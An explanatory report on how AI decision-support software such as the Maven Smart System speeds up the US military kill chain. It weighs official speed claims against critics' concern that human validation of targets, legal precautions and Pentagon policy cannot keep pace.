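# AI in the military kill chain across air and surface forces

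## The steps from contact to strike and where the time goes

A kill chain is the sequence of steps a military force uses to find a possible target, identify it, decide whether to attack it, choose who will attack, and check the result. The US Air Force lists six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Artificial intelligence now speeds up several of them, mostly through decision-support software, which finds, ranks or recommends but leaves the decision to a person. Palantir builds the Pentagon's main decision-support system, the Maven Smart System.

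The six-step formula began as a prediction by General Ronald Fogleman, then the Air Force's chief of staff. He told a symposium in October 1996 that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target" anything moving on the Earth's surface. "Engage" and "assess" were added later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000). Johnson, Green and colleagues point out in *Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain* that an interruption at any stage can break the whole process.

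The four services share a detailed manual on attacking targets that appear without notice, the ALSA Center's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), but its distribution is restricted. Outsiders have to rely on higher-level doctrine, mainly the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), which covers all the services, and the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*.

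### One contact at sea

In an invented case, small armed boats have been attacking merchant ships near a strait, and the radar of a Navy patrol aircraft picks up a moving, boat-sized object. At this stage the object is a contact, meaning that a sensor has detected it but nobody has identified it.

**Find.** The staff decide whether the contact deserves more attention. They can drop it, add it to the no-strike list, pass it to the planners for later targeting, keep looking, or send it on for immediate targeting. Commanders set their priorities beforehand so that the people directing the sensors know what to look for.

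**Fix.** The staff use other sensors to identify the contact and locate it precisely. The U.S. Air Force recognises three levels of identification: whether the contact is friendly, hostile or neutral; what type of craft it is; and, where possible, what it intends. The staff have to infer intent from clues such as the contact's course relative to friendly forces. In this case, the boat might be a hostile fast attack craft heading towards a tanker. The evidence could come from a camera, the boat's radar and radio emissions, or an electronic query that friendly craft can answer. The staff also estimate how long the boat will stay within reach of a weapon.

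**Track.** A track is the running record of one contact's position and movement, built from one or more sensors. Someone has to keep it unbroken until the engagement ends. If the aircraft loses the boat among fishing vessels, the staff must fix and perhaps find it again, because the boat that reappears may be a different one.

Most of the deciding happens in the **target** step. It starts with target validation, which means confirming that the boat is what it was reported to be, that the law permits an attack and that attacking it still serves the commander's aim. The staff then estimate the likely harm to civilians and work out courses of action, including who would do what, when and at what risk. Shooter assignment is the choice of unit and weapon to use against the boat. The shooter can be an aircraft, a ship, a ground battery or anything else able to act against it. The choice depends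 on fuel, munitions, weather, range, enemy defences and how precisely the boat's position is known. The staff also carry out deconfliction, which means arranging the attack in space and time so that friendly forces do not hit, obstruct or duplicate one another. The step ends with engagement approval, when someone with the authority decides that the validated target may be attacked now.

**Engage.** The staff confirm again that the boat is hostile and send the order, which the shooter has to receive and understand. The staff keep checking the boat's identity during the attack in case something changes.

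In the **assess** step, sensors observe the result of the strike. A confirmed miss can justify an immediate second attack. Otherwise, the Joint Chiefs of Staff consider first-look damage reports generally insufficient grounds for recommending one.

Identification is part of "fix", while validation, shooter assignment, deconfliction and approval are all part of "target". The work is divided unevenly among the six steps, which a diagram with six equal boxes doesn't show. The Air Force acknowledges that "target" can be the longest step because it has so many requirements to satisfy.

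The boundaries between steps are partly a matter of convention. Johnson and colleagues, at the Naval Postgraduate School, split the naval kill chain into 28 functions and put target validation under "track", while the Joint Chiefs make it the first part of "target". The naval list does not name deconfliction; the nearest entry is a check on how close friendly forces are. Johnson and colleagues also stress that the functions overlap and recur. Finding and fixing never stop, every detected object needs its own track, and only the contacts that look like threats move on to later steps. A ship's crew on watch may have many chains running at once, at different stages.

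### Planned targets, sudden targets and who may approve them

The boat is a case of dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that appear during operations, whereas deliberate targeting deals with those that planners know about in time to schedule. Air forces separate the two by the air tasking order, which assigns missions for a period of usually 24 hours. Preparing an order takes 72 to 96 hours, so an air headquarters is normally working on about five at once, from one whose results it is assessing to one whose objectives it is still setting. Any target that appears after the order goes out is left to dynamic targeting, and the staff may have only minutes to deal with it.

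Deliberate and dynamic targeting involve substantially the same steps but differ in the time available for them. The U.S. Air Force says it is a mistake to equate deliberate targeting with buildings and dynamic targeting with vehicles. Planners can schedule an attack on a mobile launcher if they know enough about how it usually operates. They can also put a mission on call against a building that becomes a target only when a certain person enters. A bridge already on the schedule can require dynamic targeting if enemy troops reach it sooner than expected.

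Planned and sudden targets also differ in how the aircrew gets authority to engage. The joint force commander, who commands the units of all services in an operation, holds that authority and can delegate it. For a planned target, approval comes with the order, so the crew normally takes off with authority to engage within the rules the order sets. For a sudden target, the joint force commander may delegate authority to the air component commander, who may pass it down to the director of the air operations center or the chief of its combat operations division. The crew may still need clearance from a controller, such as one aboard a radar aircraft. If planners expect civilian harm above a set threshold, the case goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

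The time these arrangements take varies enormously. During NATO's 1999 air war over Kosovo, more than a dozen nations voted on possible targets, and approval took an average of 14 days per target, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Compressing the Kill Chain* (2003). Better sensors would not have shortened that delay. To limit such delays, the doctrine calls for settling as much as possible in advance and giving the authority to whichever command post has the best information and a direct line to the shooter.

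### When the sensor and the shooter belong to different services

"Multi-domain" refers to operations that cross between space, air, land, sea and cyberspace. The Pentagon calls its effort to connect them Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, or CJADC2. GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors, describes it as a concept for linking selected US assets across all five domains and with those of allies. In a hypothetical case in Stars and Stripes (2025), Navy ships or Air Force jets detect a target and pass the data on for rapid analysis, and ground forces then strike it.

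In that setting, a Navy aircraft detects the boat, the decision-maker sits in an air operations center on land, and the nearest suitable shooter is an Army rocket battery on the coast. Every handover is between organisations with their own command systems and message formats. It may also need another commander's consent, since the air component commander can redirect only forces under their own control. By contrast, an armed drone can sometimes find, fix and engage a target with very little coordination, because it carries both the sensor and the weapon.

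In South Korea, for example, North Korean long-range artillery threatens Seoul from bunkers and tunnels. Often the first sign of a gun is its shell in the air, which a US Army radar detects. If Army artillery is in range, its rounds can land within a few minutes. If not, the fires cell passes the target to a higher headquarters, which relays it to Air Force controllers, who pass it to the nearest fighter without a task. Done by hand, that relay regularly takes more than 20 minutes. *The Future of Air-Ground Integration* (Kruger, Molinari and Baumann, 2021) traces the delay to the lack of a direct link. The data must go up by data link, chat and voice to the first headquarters that has both air and ground controllers. The Army's artillery network and the Air Force's main data link use different message formats, so somebody had to copy the fields from one into the other. Pilots and artillery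 officers in Korea had a company adapt software to translate the messages automatically.

The most useful evidence on where time goes comes from Captain Alex Milhous, an Air Force intelligence officer whose intelligence collection plans had achieved very little over two years. To find out why, he analyzed data from dozens of large-force exercise missions. Flick's *Winning The Counterland Battle By Enabling Sensor-to-shooter Automation*, published by the ALSA Center in November 2021, reports that the individual assets responsible for each part of the chain rarely failed, but information moved between them too slowly to keep up with the enemy.

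According to Flick, an A-10 attack pilot, it regularly took dozens of minutes to turn raw sensor data into a report that a pilot could use. One analyst might have an intercept that placed a missile system within a three-by-six-mile box, while another database held a photograph that would show exactly where it was. Somebody had to notice the connection, ask a colleague to look and wait for the colleague to see the request, and sometimes this never happened. People then retyped the answer from one system into another, and these handovers introduced errors as well as delays. In Weapons School exercises, about 30 percent of the reports contained some error when compared with the original database entry.

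The remedy was fairly simple software. Analysts wrote if-then rules that searched the databases for a system's unmistakable signature, then discarded anything with too vague a location or outside the mission area. In Flick's invented example, the three filters cut five billion pieces of information to 10,000, then to 50, then to five, and the program posted those five in the right chat rooms. At a 2021 conference, a working group tried the tools on one especially hard kill chain. Message translation alone saved about 5 minutes, and the enemy system still survived. Automated reporting saved another 20 minutes, and combining the two brought the total saving to 30.

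This evidence is limited because Flick does not give the length of the original chain or break it down by step, and he worked on one of the tools himself. The 30 minutes could have been most of the chain or a small part of it. But older accounts point the same way. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported two training flights from around 2000, in which British Harrier pilots needed about ten minutes to locate a target from spoken directions and F-16 pilots with a rudimentary data link needed less than one. Much of the delay was clerical, and neither of Flick's tools used machine learning.

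### Why the slowest steps set the pace

The US military wanted to shorten the kill chain long before the current wave of AI. GAO's *Joint Warfighting* (2001) concluded from the Gulf War and Kosovo that enemies could move missile launchers to safety in less time than US forces needed to get from sensor to shooter. Over Kosovo, passing a newly found target to nearby aircraft sometimes took as little as 12 minutes, and General John Jumper, then head of Air Combat Command, wanted "single-digit minutes". Major General Daniel Leaf, who had commanded a fighter wing in that war, pointed out that no data link will produce a nine-minute kill chain if the aircraft is 20 minutes away.

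A worked example, with illustrative figures that come from no real operation, shows how widely this limitation applies. Suppose five steps follow one another and take an hour in total. AI then makes identification 100 times faster, and later does the same for shooter assignment.

| Work | Minutes at the start | Identification 100 times faster | Assignment 100 times faster too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
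| Validation | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Shooter assignment | 10 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Deconfliction | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Engagement | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Total** | **60** | **about 45** | **about 35** |

Making identification a hundred times faster cuts the 60-minute total by about a quarter. Doing the same for assignment brings it down to about 35 minutes, 85 percent of which goes to validation and deconfliction. Speeding up identification and assignment further would save almost no time, because the chain would still take 35 minutes even if both were instant. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of the original time *T* becomes *s* times faster, the new time is *T* × (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*), which never falls below *T* × (1 − *p*) however large *s* grows. Here *p* is 25 minutes out of 60, so the two hundredfold gains make the whole chain only 1.7 times faster.

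The time each step takes also limits how many targets the chain can handle. A single team that needs 15 minutes to validate each target can handle four an hour. If identifications arrive faster than that, they wait in a queue or the team spends less time on each.

The example is too simple because it runs the steps one after another, while doctrine encourages staffs to do as much as they can at the same time. If the staff began shooter assignment and deconfliction while validation was still going on, the original hour would shrink to 45 minutes without new software, saving about as much time as identifying contacts 100 times faster. But the staff would waste effort whenever validation failed, and the validators would probably feel some pressure, knowing that a shooter was already waiting. Commanders can also allow less time for the slow steps, but the U.S. Air Force warns that a compressed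 decision cycle brings more risk because it leaves too little time for detailed coordination and deconfliction. The dangers it lists include friendly fire, harm to civilians and two units attacking the same target.

The broadest disagreement about AI in the kill chain is whether the speed is worth those risks. The same doctrine tells commanders to weigh them against the danger of acting too late, when the boat has already reached the tanker. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, which the monitoring group Airwars made with the AI Now Institute, argues that the rush to make more decisions faster risks deadly mistakes and that human oversight is steadily disappearing. A narrower dispute concerns the 15 minutes of validation. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may produce results faster than people can authenticate them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting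 may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Supporters have to show either that people can check at the new speed or that the check can safely change.

Identification and validation may not be the real limit on speed. In Milhous's exercise data, handovers appear to matter more, and Kruger and colleagues expected the gains from their automation to disappear if controllers had to clear friendly aircraft out of the way before every fire mission. Six years into CJADC2, GAO found the services still pursuing their projects largely in isolation.

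## The case for using AI to speed up targeting

Supporters of faster targeting usually start by pointing out that militaries collect more data than anyone has time to read. General Joseph Votel led US Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, from 2016 to 2019. He told Schogol (2026), in *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, that his forces had too few analysts to use much of the huge amount of information they gathered about terrorists. He favours using AI in target selection because software processes data much faster than people. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its images. The Pentagon collects far more than Maxar does, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer by two analysts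 at CSIS, a Washington think tank.

Commanders also want speed because targets move or suddenly become more important. Missile launchers and small boats are obvious examples, but General Tommy Franks, who commanded the 2003 invasion of Iraq, also needed speed for targets his staff already had on file. In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), one of whom saw this first-hand, describe his frustration at waiting three or four days to strike a couple of dozen targets that had newly become urgent. It was too late to swap them into the planned missions, and there were too many for the few aircraft on call for dynamic targeting.

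AI could also save staff time. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, the programme that produced the Maven Smart System, said in March 2026 that people used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, described people moving detections by hand between eight or nine systems. If software gathers the data, a small staff can handle more targets or spend longer on each. The CSIS analysts think targeting decisions can be made faster with no loss of rigour or judgement, though they cite no measurement of either.

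### "AI supports, humans decide"

Nobody making this case in public proposes to let software approve strikes. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, promised in March 2026, during the war with Iran, that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. In the same statement he said AI tools had cut work that used to take hours, and sometimes days, to seconds.

Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula, who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, distinguishes AI that supports the kill chain from AI that controls it. In his view, automation in targeting is not new, and it is acceptable as long as commanders and operators keep appropriate judgement over the use of force. Stanley goes further. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports his view that combining people and machines would drastically reduce errors. He told a conference that both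 make mistakes when working alone, and that he wants teams in which the machine processes data quickly while a person supplies context and legal judgement.

In this view, AI is used mainly in the "find" and "fix" steps and in the clerical parts of "target", while people keep validation and engagement approval. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, supports that description. Algorithms do particular jobs, such as combining intelligence, classifying objects and comparing courses of action, rather than turning raw data into a finished, approved target.

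Deptula's distinction establishes who makes the decision, but not how much that person knows about the target beyond what the software shows. Retired Lieutenant Colonel Dean Korsak, who pressed his superiors to investigate a deadly 2019 American airstrike in Syria, told Schogol that good data and robust validation are essential alongside human oversight.

### How the Maven Smart System works

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects of interest in drone video. Analysts then typically watched the footage for sixteen hours a day. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir became the main contractor. "Maven" still refers to a wider programme that includes algorithms for recognising targets. Users see the output of those algorithms, along with much else, on a platform called the Maven Smart System.

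Better image recognition was not enough. In his testimony to a House subcommittee, *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) recalls that good models were of little use to analysts still working with PowerPoint slides and eight disconnected screens. This fits Captain Milhous's finding about slow handovers. Maven's engineers sat with military users and rebuilt the workflow around them.

The invented case of the armed boat near the strait shows what the resulting software does at each step.

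The system puts drone video, satellite radar images, signals intelligence, documents and other sources on a single map, which also shows friendly forces. Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024 and has added more since. The patrol aircraft's radar report would therefore appear beside any satellite picture or radio intercept from the same patch of sea.

**Detection.** Computer-vision models search the video and satellite pictures for possible targets. When a model finds one, a yellow box appears around it on the user's screen.

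An analyst looks at the box and accepts or rejects the label. CSIS calls this validation, but it is narrower than target validation in military doctrine because the analyst confirms only that the object is a small boat, not that it is a lawful target.

Once the user selects the boat as a target, an algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft, ships or batteries that could strike it. The user can compare the options by time to strike, distance and fuel.

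**Approval and tasking.** The software sends the request up the chain of command. If the commander approves and the shooter is an Army battery, the system sends the target's details and the fire order directly to the artillery's control system, so nobody has to retype them.

In the **assessment** step, the user watches the result through the same sensor feeds and stores the damage report in the system.

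Much of this description comes from Pentagon demonstrations, Palantir's documents and interviews in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. These sources are better evidence of what the software offers than of how tired staff use it in a war.

Language models are a later addition. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that they help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and develop courses of action. They can also search thousands of detections from the vision models for patterns over time. An analyst might ask whether similar boats left the same harbour before each earlier attack. Other tools answer questions about documents that users upload, let people without programming skills build small applications, and help officials decide which intelligence they may share with allies, a notoriously slow process. *Agentic-AI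 tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) describes a more ambitious tool built on software agents and notes persistent concerns about how much power such agents should have and who governs them.

Maven used Anthropic's Claude as its language model until Anthropic refused to drop contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. By September 2026, Maven had been running on other companies' models for months (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). That month an appeals court upheld the designation two to one, although a court had ruled against the government in a related case in August (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). Anthropic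 asked the full appeals court for a rehearing (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*), and in late November *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) said the court would probably grant one.

Maven has spread quickly. It had about 20,000 users in May 2025. A year later, Stanley told Congress that it had more than 50,000, and *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports more than 100,000 in September 2026. The AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026). In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense ordered that Maven become a program of record, which gives it a regular place in the budget. Yet in November the Pentagon would not confirm who directs it.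 *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Stanley's office, now the Super Intelligence Office, had removed all but its top two positions from its website.

Wide use of the software shows that military staffs want it, or at least that their commanders want them to have it, but it is weaker evidence that targeting has improved. During the war with Iran, use of Maven's language models peaked at about 20 billion tokens (fragments of text) a day. When Breaking Defense asked what this use had produced, the Pentagon declined to give specific examples from the conflict.

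### Scarlet Dragon: 20 people against 2,000

The best-known evidence that Maven saves labour comes from the 18th Airborne Corps, an Army formation that deploys at short notice. In 2020 the corps began a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. General John Cogbill of the corps told a conference that the original idea was to take in surveillance data from a broad area, use AI to spot potential targets, and pass them digitally to a shooter (MeriTalk, 2024).

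The first test with Maven, in August 2020, did not go especially well. The corps continued in 90-day cycles, each time trying new software in an exercise and giving the developers feedback. Participants practised the whole chain, from finding and identifying possible targets, through selecting the lawful ones, to ranking them and assigning them to firing units. They began with simple simulations and progressed to firing live rounds at practice targets. By 2022 Maven was central to the corps's targeting. The exercises have since grown, and in December 2025 units tested drones and counter-drone defences while sharing targeting data through Maven, according to the Pentagon.

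*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the corps's use of Maven with the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many people consider that cell the most efficient in American military history. Probasco writes that the corps matched its performance using Maven and roughly 20 people, while the cell had used more than 2,000.

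Probasco set out to explain how the corps, the Pentagon and at least 21 companies managed to build the system. Her team interviewed people involved between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise. She left out details of how the military uses Maven because it was a working system. The study therefore contains no figures for targets per hour, minutes per target or wrong identifications. It also doesn't define the "performance" that the 20 people matched, and the comparison has no footnote. The corps shared data from the system with her team, so better numbers may exist, but she did not publish them.

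The two headcounts also may not cover the same work. The 20 worked in the corps's targeting cell, while the 2,000 are the staff from whom the earlier cell "benefitted", which could include people who worked far from it. If so, a fair count for Maven would include the engineers whom Probasco's team saw working beside the soldiers, and perhaps the developers too. The 2003 cell was also fighting a war, whereas the corps was shooting at practice targets.

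Later accounts have made the claim sound firmer than it was. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that 20 people did targeting work that had required 2,000, and they use that ratio as a benchmark for other military tasks. They also describe Maven's success with the corps as deliberate targeting, although the original comparison was with a cell for time-critical targets. The labour saving is probably real, since so much of the old work was copying and searching, but the hundredfold figure is an estimate that nobody outside the programme can check.

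The comparison is also hard to reconcile with the claim that AI gives people more time to judge. Cukor did not say that his 3 percent figure applied to the 2003 cell, but if it did, the cell's 2,000 people did as much analysis as 60 people working on nothing else. Even if software took over all the gathering, 20 people could do only a third as much analysis, so for the same number of targets, each would get a third of the human analysis it got before. These assumptions are crude, because many of the 2,000 were surely not analysts and software now does some of the analysis itself. But a commander who uses the time saved to cut staff or strike more targets cannot also use it for longer deliberation.

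Army leaders hope to use Maven to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose and which to dismiss. If a cell of 20 divided that work equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. Probasco reports no exercise that reached this goal. Writing about ammunition planning, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco observe that a staff can use the time it saves to react sooner or to review its plans for longer. They also warn that leaders may underestimate how many people and how much time judgement still requires.

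Soldiers at Scarlet Dragon did not simply accept the system's output, which supports the optimists. When they noticed that changing weather had made an algorithm less accurate, they worked with the developers to improve it, and in some cases operators switched algorithms off after seeing their accuracy drop. These soldiers knew the system well, but unlike most of Maven's 100,000 users, they had spent months working beside its developers.

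### What "days into seconds" measures

In his May 2026 testimony, Stanley credits Maven and a related data platform with compressing "targeting timelines from days into seconds". He also writes that the department has cut the time needed to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region from weeks to hours. The figures differ, so the two claims presumably concern different tasks. He does not say when either period starts or ends.

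| Claim | Task named | What the clock could plausibly cover |
|---|---|---|
| Stanley: days into seconds | "Targeting timelines" | Searching data until a possible target appears on a screen |
| Stanley: weeks to hours | Synchronising targeting across a region | Getting headquarters and units to agree on targets, shooters and timing |
| Cooper: hours or days into seconds | "Processes" | Analysis before a person decides |
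| Tucker: within seconds | New target options for commanders | A request from the commander until a list appears |

The last column is inference, but the physical limits are firm. An aircraft rarely reaches its target in seconds, and a lawyer can't weigh the likely harm to civilians in that time. A timeline measured in seconds must therefore end before the strike, and almost certainly before validation. Cooper's wording fits this reading, since he separates the fast processes from the final decisions that people make. Stanley's phrase "targeting timelines", however, seems to cover the whole chain.

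The other well-known figure has the same problem. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had added a fivefold increase. If the gains multiply, targeting becomes 50 times faster, and a kill chain that took an hour would take 72 seconds. Amdahl's law makes that very hard to achieve for the whole chain, because validation, deconfliction, approval and the weapon's flight would all have to fit into those 72 seconds. The figure makes sense only for part of the work, such as finding and sorting possible targets.

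The gains may still be real. Software can search a database in seconds, and if that search used to take an analyst two days, then "days into seconds" is true of the search. But readers of the testimony cannot tell whether checking a target also became faster, or whether the claim includes that time at all. To settle that, the Pentagon would have to publish the times from first detection to label, label to validation, validation to approval, and approval to impact. It would also help to know how many proposed targets people rejected before and after Maven arrived.

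Stanley also offers the war as proof, citing more than 13,000 targets struck. That total measures what the whole force did, and AI was only one part of it. Georgia Tech (2026) attributes the US military's performance in Venezuela and Iran to decades of trial and error in refining how it gathers intelligence, analyses targets and coordinates operations between services. On that view, AI was useful because it sped up an already well-practised process.

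### Whether rivals will automate anyway

Supporters also argue that the United States has no choice. Retired Lieutenant General Ross Coffman, a former deputy commander of Army Futures Command, told Schogol that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran are aiming to replace humans with AI. He gave the example of a weapon that fires automatically when its AI-enabled sensor detects movement. Supporters argue that if rivals take people out of the chain, their forces will shoot first, and an American commander who insists on slower methods will lose.

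Coffman may be right about the rivals' intentions, but he names no programme, document or official in support. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite work on China's experiments with tactical and strategic decision-support systems, the same broad class of software as Maven. These experiments show that China wants faster analysis, but not whether its commanders intend to give up the final decision, just as Maven does not show that American commanders do. For Russia, Coffman offers only his own assessment.

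Stanley bases the argument on national investment in AI, not on rivals removing people from the kill chain. He told Congress that China had invested an estimated $150 billion to $300 billion in the energy and computing infrastructure behind AI, compared with tens of billions in coordinated federal investment in the United States. He thinks the US military is better at putting the technology into service, and that its rivals can win only by controlling the means of producing AI. This supports building data centres and fielding software quickly, but has no direct bearing on how long a person should spend validating a target.

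The competition argument is strongest in missile defence, where the enemy sets the deadline. A ship's crew must complete every step before the incoming missile arrives. The Patriot and Aegis air defence systems, which the United States deployed in the 1980s, can engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once their operators activate that mode.

Most targeting is less constrained, and in those cases an adversary's speed does not show which step to speed up. Suppose a rival needs 30 minutes from detection to strike and the United States needs 60. The United States then has a reason to save half an hour, but it could do so by translating messages automatically, delegating authority to a lower headquarters or starting to assign shooters while validation is still under way. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that AI does not necessarily speed up every step equally. Coffman's automatic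 weapon removes the human decision to engage, whereas Maven mainly speeds up finding targets and choosing shooters. Even a complete account of what rivals are building would therefore not show that Americans should check targets faster.

Supporters reply that once software has removed the clerical delays, validation and deconfliction take up most of the remaining time, so a commander facing a faster enemy can save more time only by shortening them. A launcher that is about to fire may justify a shorter check, because people could die during the delay. The argument is weaker for a bunker, which will still be there tomorrow however fast the enemy's software is.

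## The case that human validation cannot keep pace

Most critics of AI-assisted targeting accept that a person will stay in the chain, but doubt that this person will have the time or information to change the outcome. Some made this case to members of Congress on 16 September 2026, at the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* hearing. Oliverio reports that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to guarantee control over decisions made with AI. The five witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Institute for Innovative Governance and an ethics centre at the University of Massachusetts Boston. Nobody from the Pentagon or Palantir was on the list, so the people who run the software did not answer the criticism there.

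The most concrete account of how a check could fail is a fictional scenario from Airwars and the AI Now Institute. An army is watching a community centre when a phone inside sends a text in a regional dialect. The analyst on shift cannot read it and the translator is unavailable, so the analyst has to trust a machine translation containing the words "launching soon", which trigger an emergency procedure. The software links the phone to a man called Christo and scores the likelihood that he belongs to the enemy army at seven out of ten, just enough to classify him as a member. The analyst has three minutes to review his posts, contacts, calls and movements, but runs short of time, skips the remaining evidence and confirms the score.

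The story shows how a check can fail without anybody breaking a rule, but not how often this happens, because the storytellers chose the three minutes. A person reviewed the evidence and a commander signed off, but the deadline that made the review so thin came from the same unverified translation that had made Christo a suspect.

### Four jobs called validation

People in this debate use "validation" to mean at least four different tasks, and a person can do only some of them by clicking a mouse. The armed boat near the strait illustrates the difference.

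| Job | Question about the boat | What a click can do |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming the machine's label | Is this object a small boat? | The whole job, if the picture is clear and the analyst looks at it |
| Confirming that the target is lawful and current | Is it one of the boats attacking merchant ships, and is that still true? | Record a conclusion that somebody has reached by other means |
| Estimating civilian harm | Who else is aboard or nearby, and what would this weapon do to them? | Accept a number that software has calculated |
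| Approving the attack | May this shooter attack it now? | The whole job, if the person has the authority |

An experienced analyst can confirm a label in seconds. The picture contains nearly everything the analyst needs, and a wrong label is often visible.

A picture of the boat cannot show whether it is a lawful target. Target validation, in the doctrinal sense, requires somebody to find out where the boat came from, how old the reports about it are and whether any of them point to a fishing crew.

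Estimating civilian harm requires different information, such as the weapon's blast radius, the traffic in the strait and the time of day. Software can do much of the calculation, but a person still has to weigh the expected harm against the military advantage, and no formula converts one into the other.

Approval is an exercise of authority, so a click can complete it. It is just as valid if nobody has assessed lawfulness and civilian harm, so the critics put little weight on it. Admiral Cooper's promise that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot is a promise about approval. A military could also truthfully say that a human "validated" every target if an analyst had clicked on every yellow box. In Airwars's story, the analyst is supposed to establish whether Christo is a lawful target but has time only to accept the machine's label for him.

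### What the law and Pentagon policy require

Under the law of armed conflict, the people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also take feasible precautions to limit harm to civilians, and call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive. Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out these duties. The United States never ratified the protocol, but it accepts that its forces must take feasible precautions.

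"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, so the law sets no minimum time for checking a target. A ship's crew facing an incoming missile can check very little, and the law doesn't require more. A three-minute check of a bunker is much harder to excuse by citing 999 other targets in the queue, since the staff created that queue themselves. Faster software arguably raises the standard, too. If a search for recent photographs of a building now takes seconds, a staff can hardly call it impracticable.

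The main Pentagon policy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its central requirement, according to a Department of War release, is that designers build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that the people in charge of them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). An article in War on the Rocks points out that the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon, and argues that human judgement belongs mainly in the decision to authorise force before the weapon is deployed.

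For the kill chain, the bigger limitation is that the directive covers functions in weapon systems. It clearly applies to software that steers a missile towards a boat, but largely excludes headquarters software that finds the boat, ranks it and recommends a missile, because that software fires nothing and a person decides what to do with its output. In June 2026 the House Armed Services Committee proposed to close this gap with a defence bill that would make the Pentagon set rules for AI that supports or recommends decisions on the use of force, including target development and the choice of weapons. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called that a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

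A commander who strikes on the recommendation of decision-support software has the same legal duty to take precautions as one who strikes on an analyst's. But the directive's requirement that designers leave room for human judgement does not apply to this software, and neither does the review process for autonomous weapons.

It is somewhat unclear whether the directive itself has changed. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) said that a January 2026 Pentagon memo on AI had "apparently removed" the human-judgment requirement. That reading was probably too strong, because the Arms Control Association still described the requirement as established policy in July. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and called for a review every year after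 that. If the Pentagon met the early September deadline, it does not seem to have published the update, and the January 2023 version appears to be the latest one available to the public.

The same memorandum keeps commanders at every level personally accountable. Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that this places accountability inside the chain of command rather than with outside regulators. A critic quoted in Small Wars Journal wants Congress to legislate because the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise a directive on its own.

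The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the defence bill would write the "appropriate levels" phrase into law and require that operators be able to supervise and stop a system, and that the system record the data and logic behind its target selection. But neither that bill nor any other before the Senate settles how much time, information and independence a person needs for a real review, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026).

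### How many people the checking would take

Suppose a force proposes 1,000 targets a day, and it takes two person-hours to check properly whether each one is lawful and still current and what harm a strike could do to civilians. The checks would take 2,000 person-hours a day, which requires about 83 people working at all times, or 167 people on 12-hour shifts, not counting cover for days off. The volume is realistic, since the United States reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. The two hours are an assumption, and the number of people needed depends heavily on it.

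| Illustrative arrangement for 1,000 targets a day | Person-hours a day | People checking at every hour |
|---|---|---|
| Two hours for every target | 2,000 | 83 |
| Half an hour for 700 targets, two hours for 200, five hours for 100 | 1,250 | 52 |
| 29 minutes for every target | 480 | 20 |
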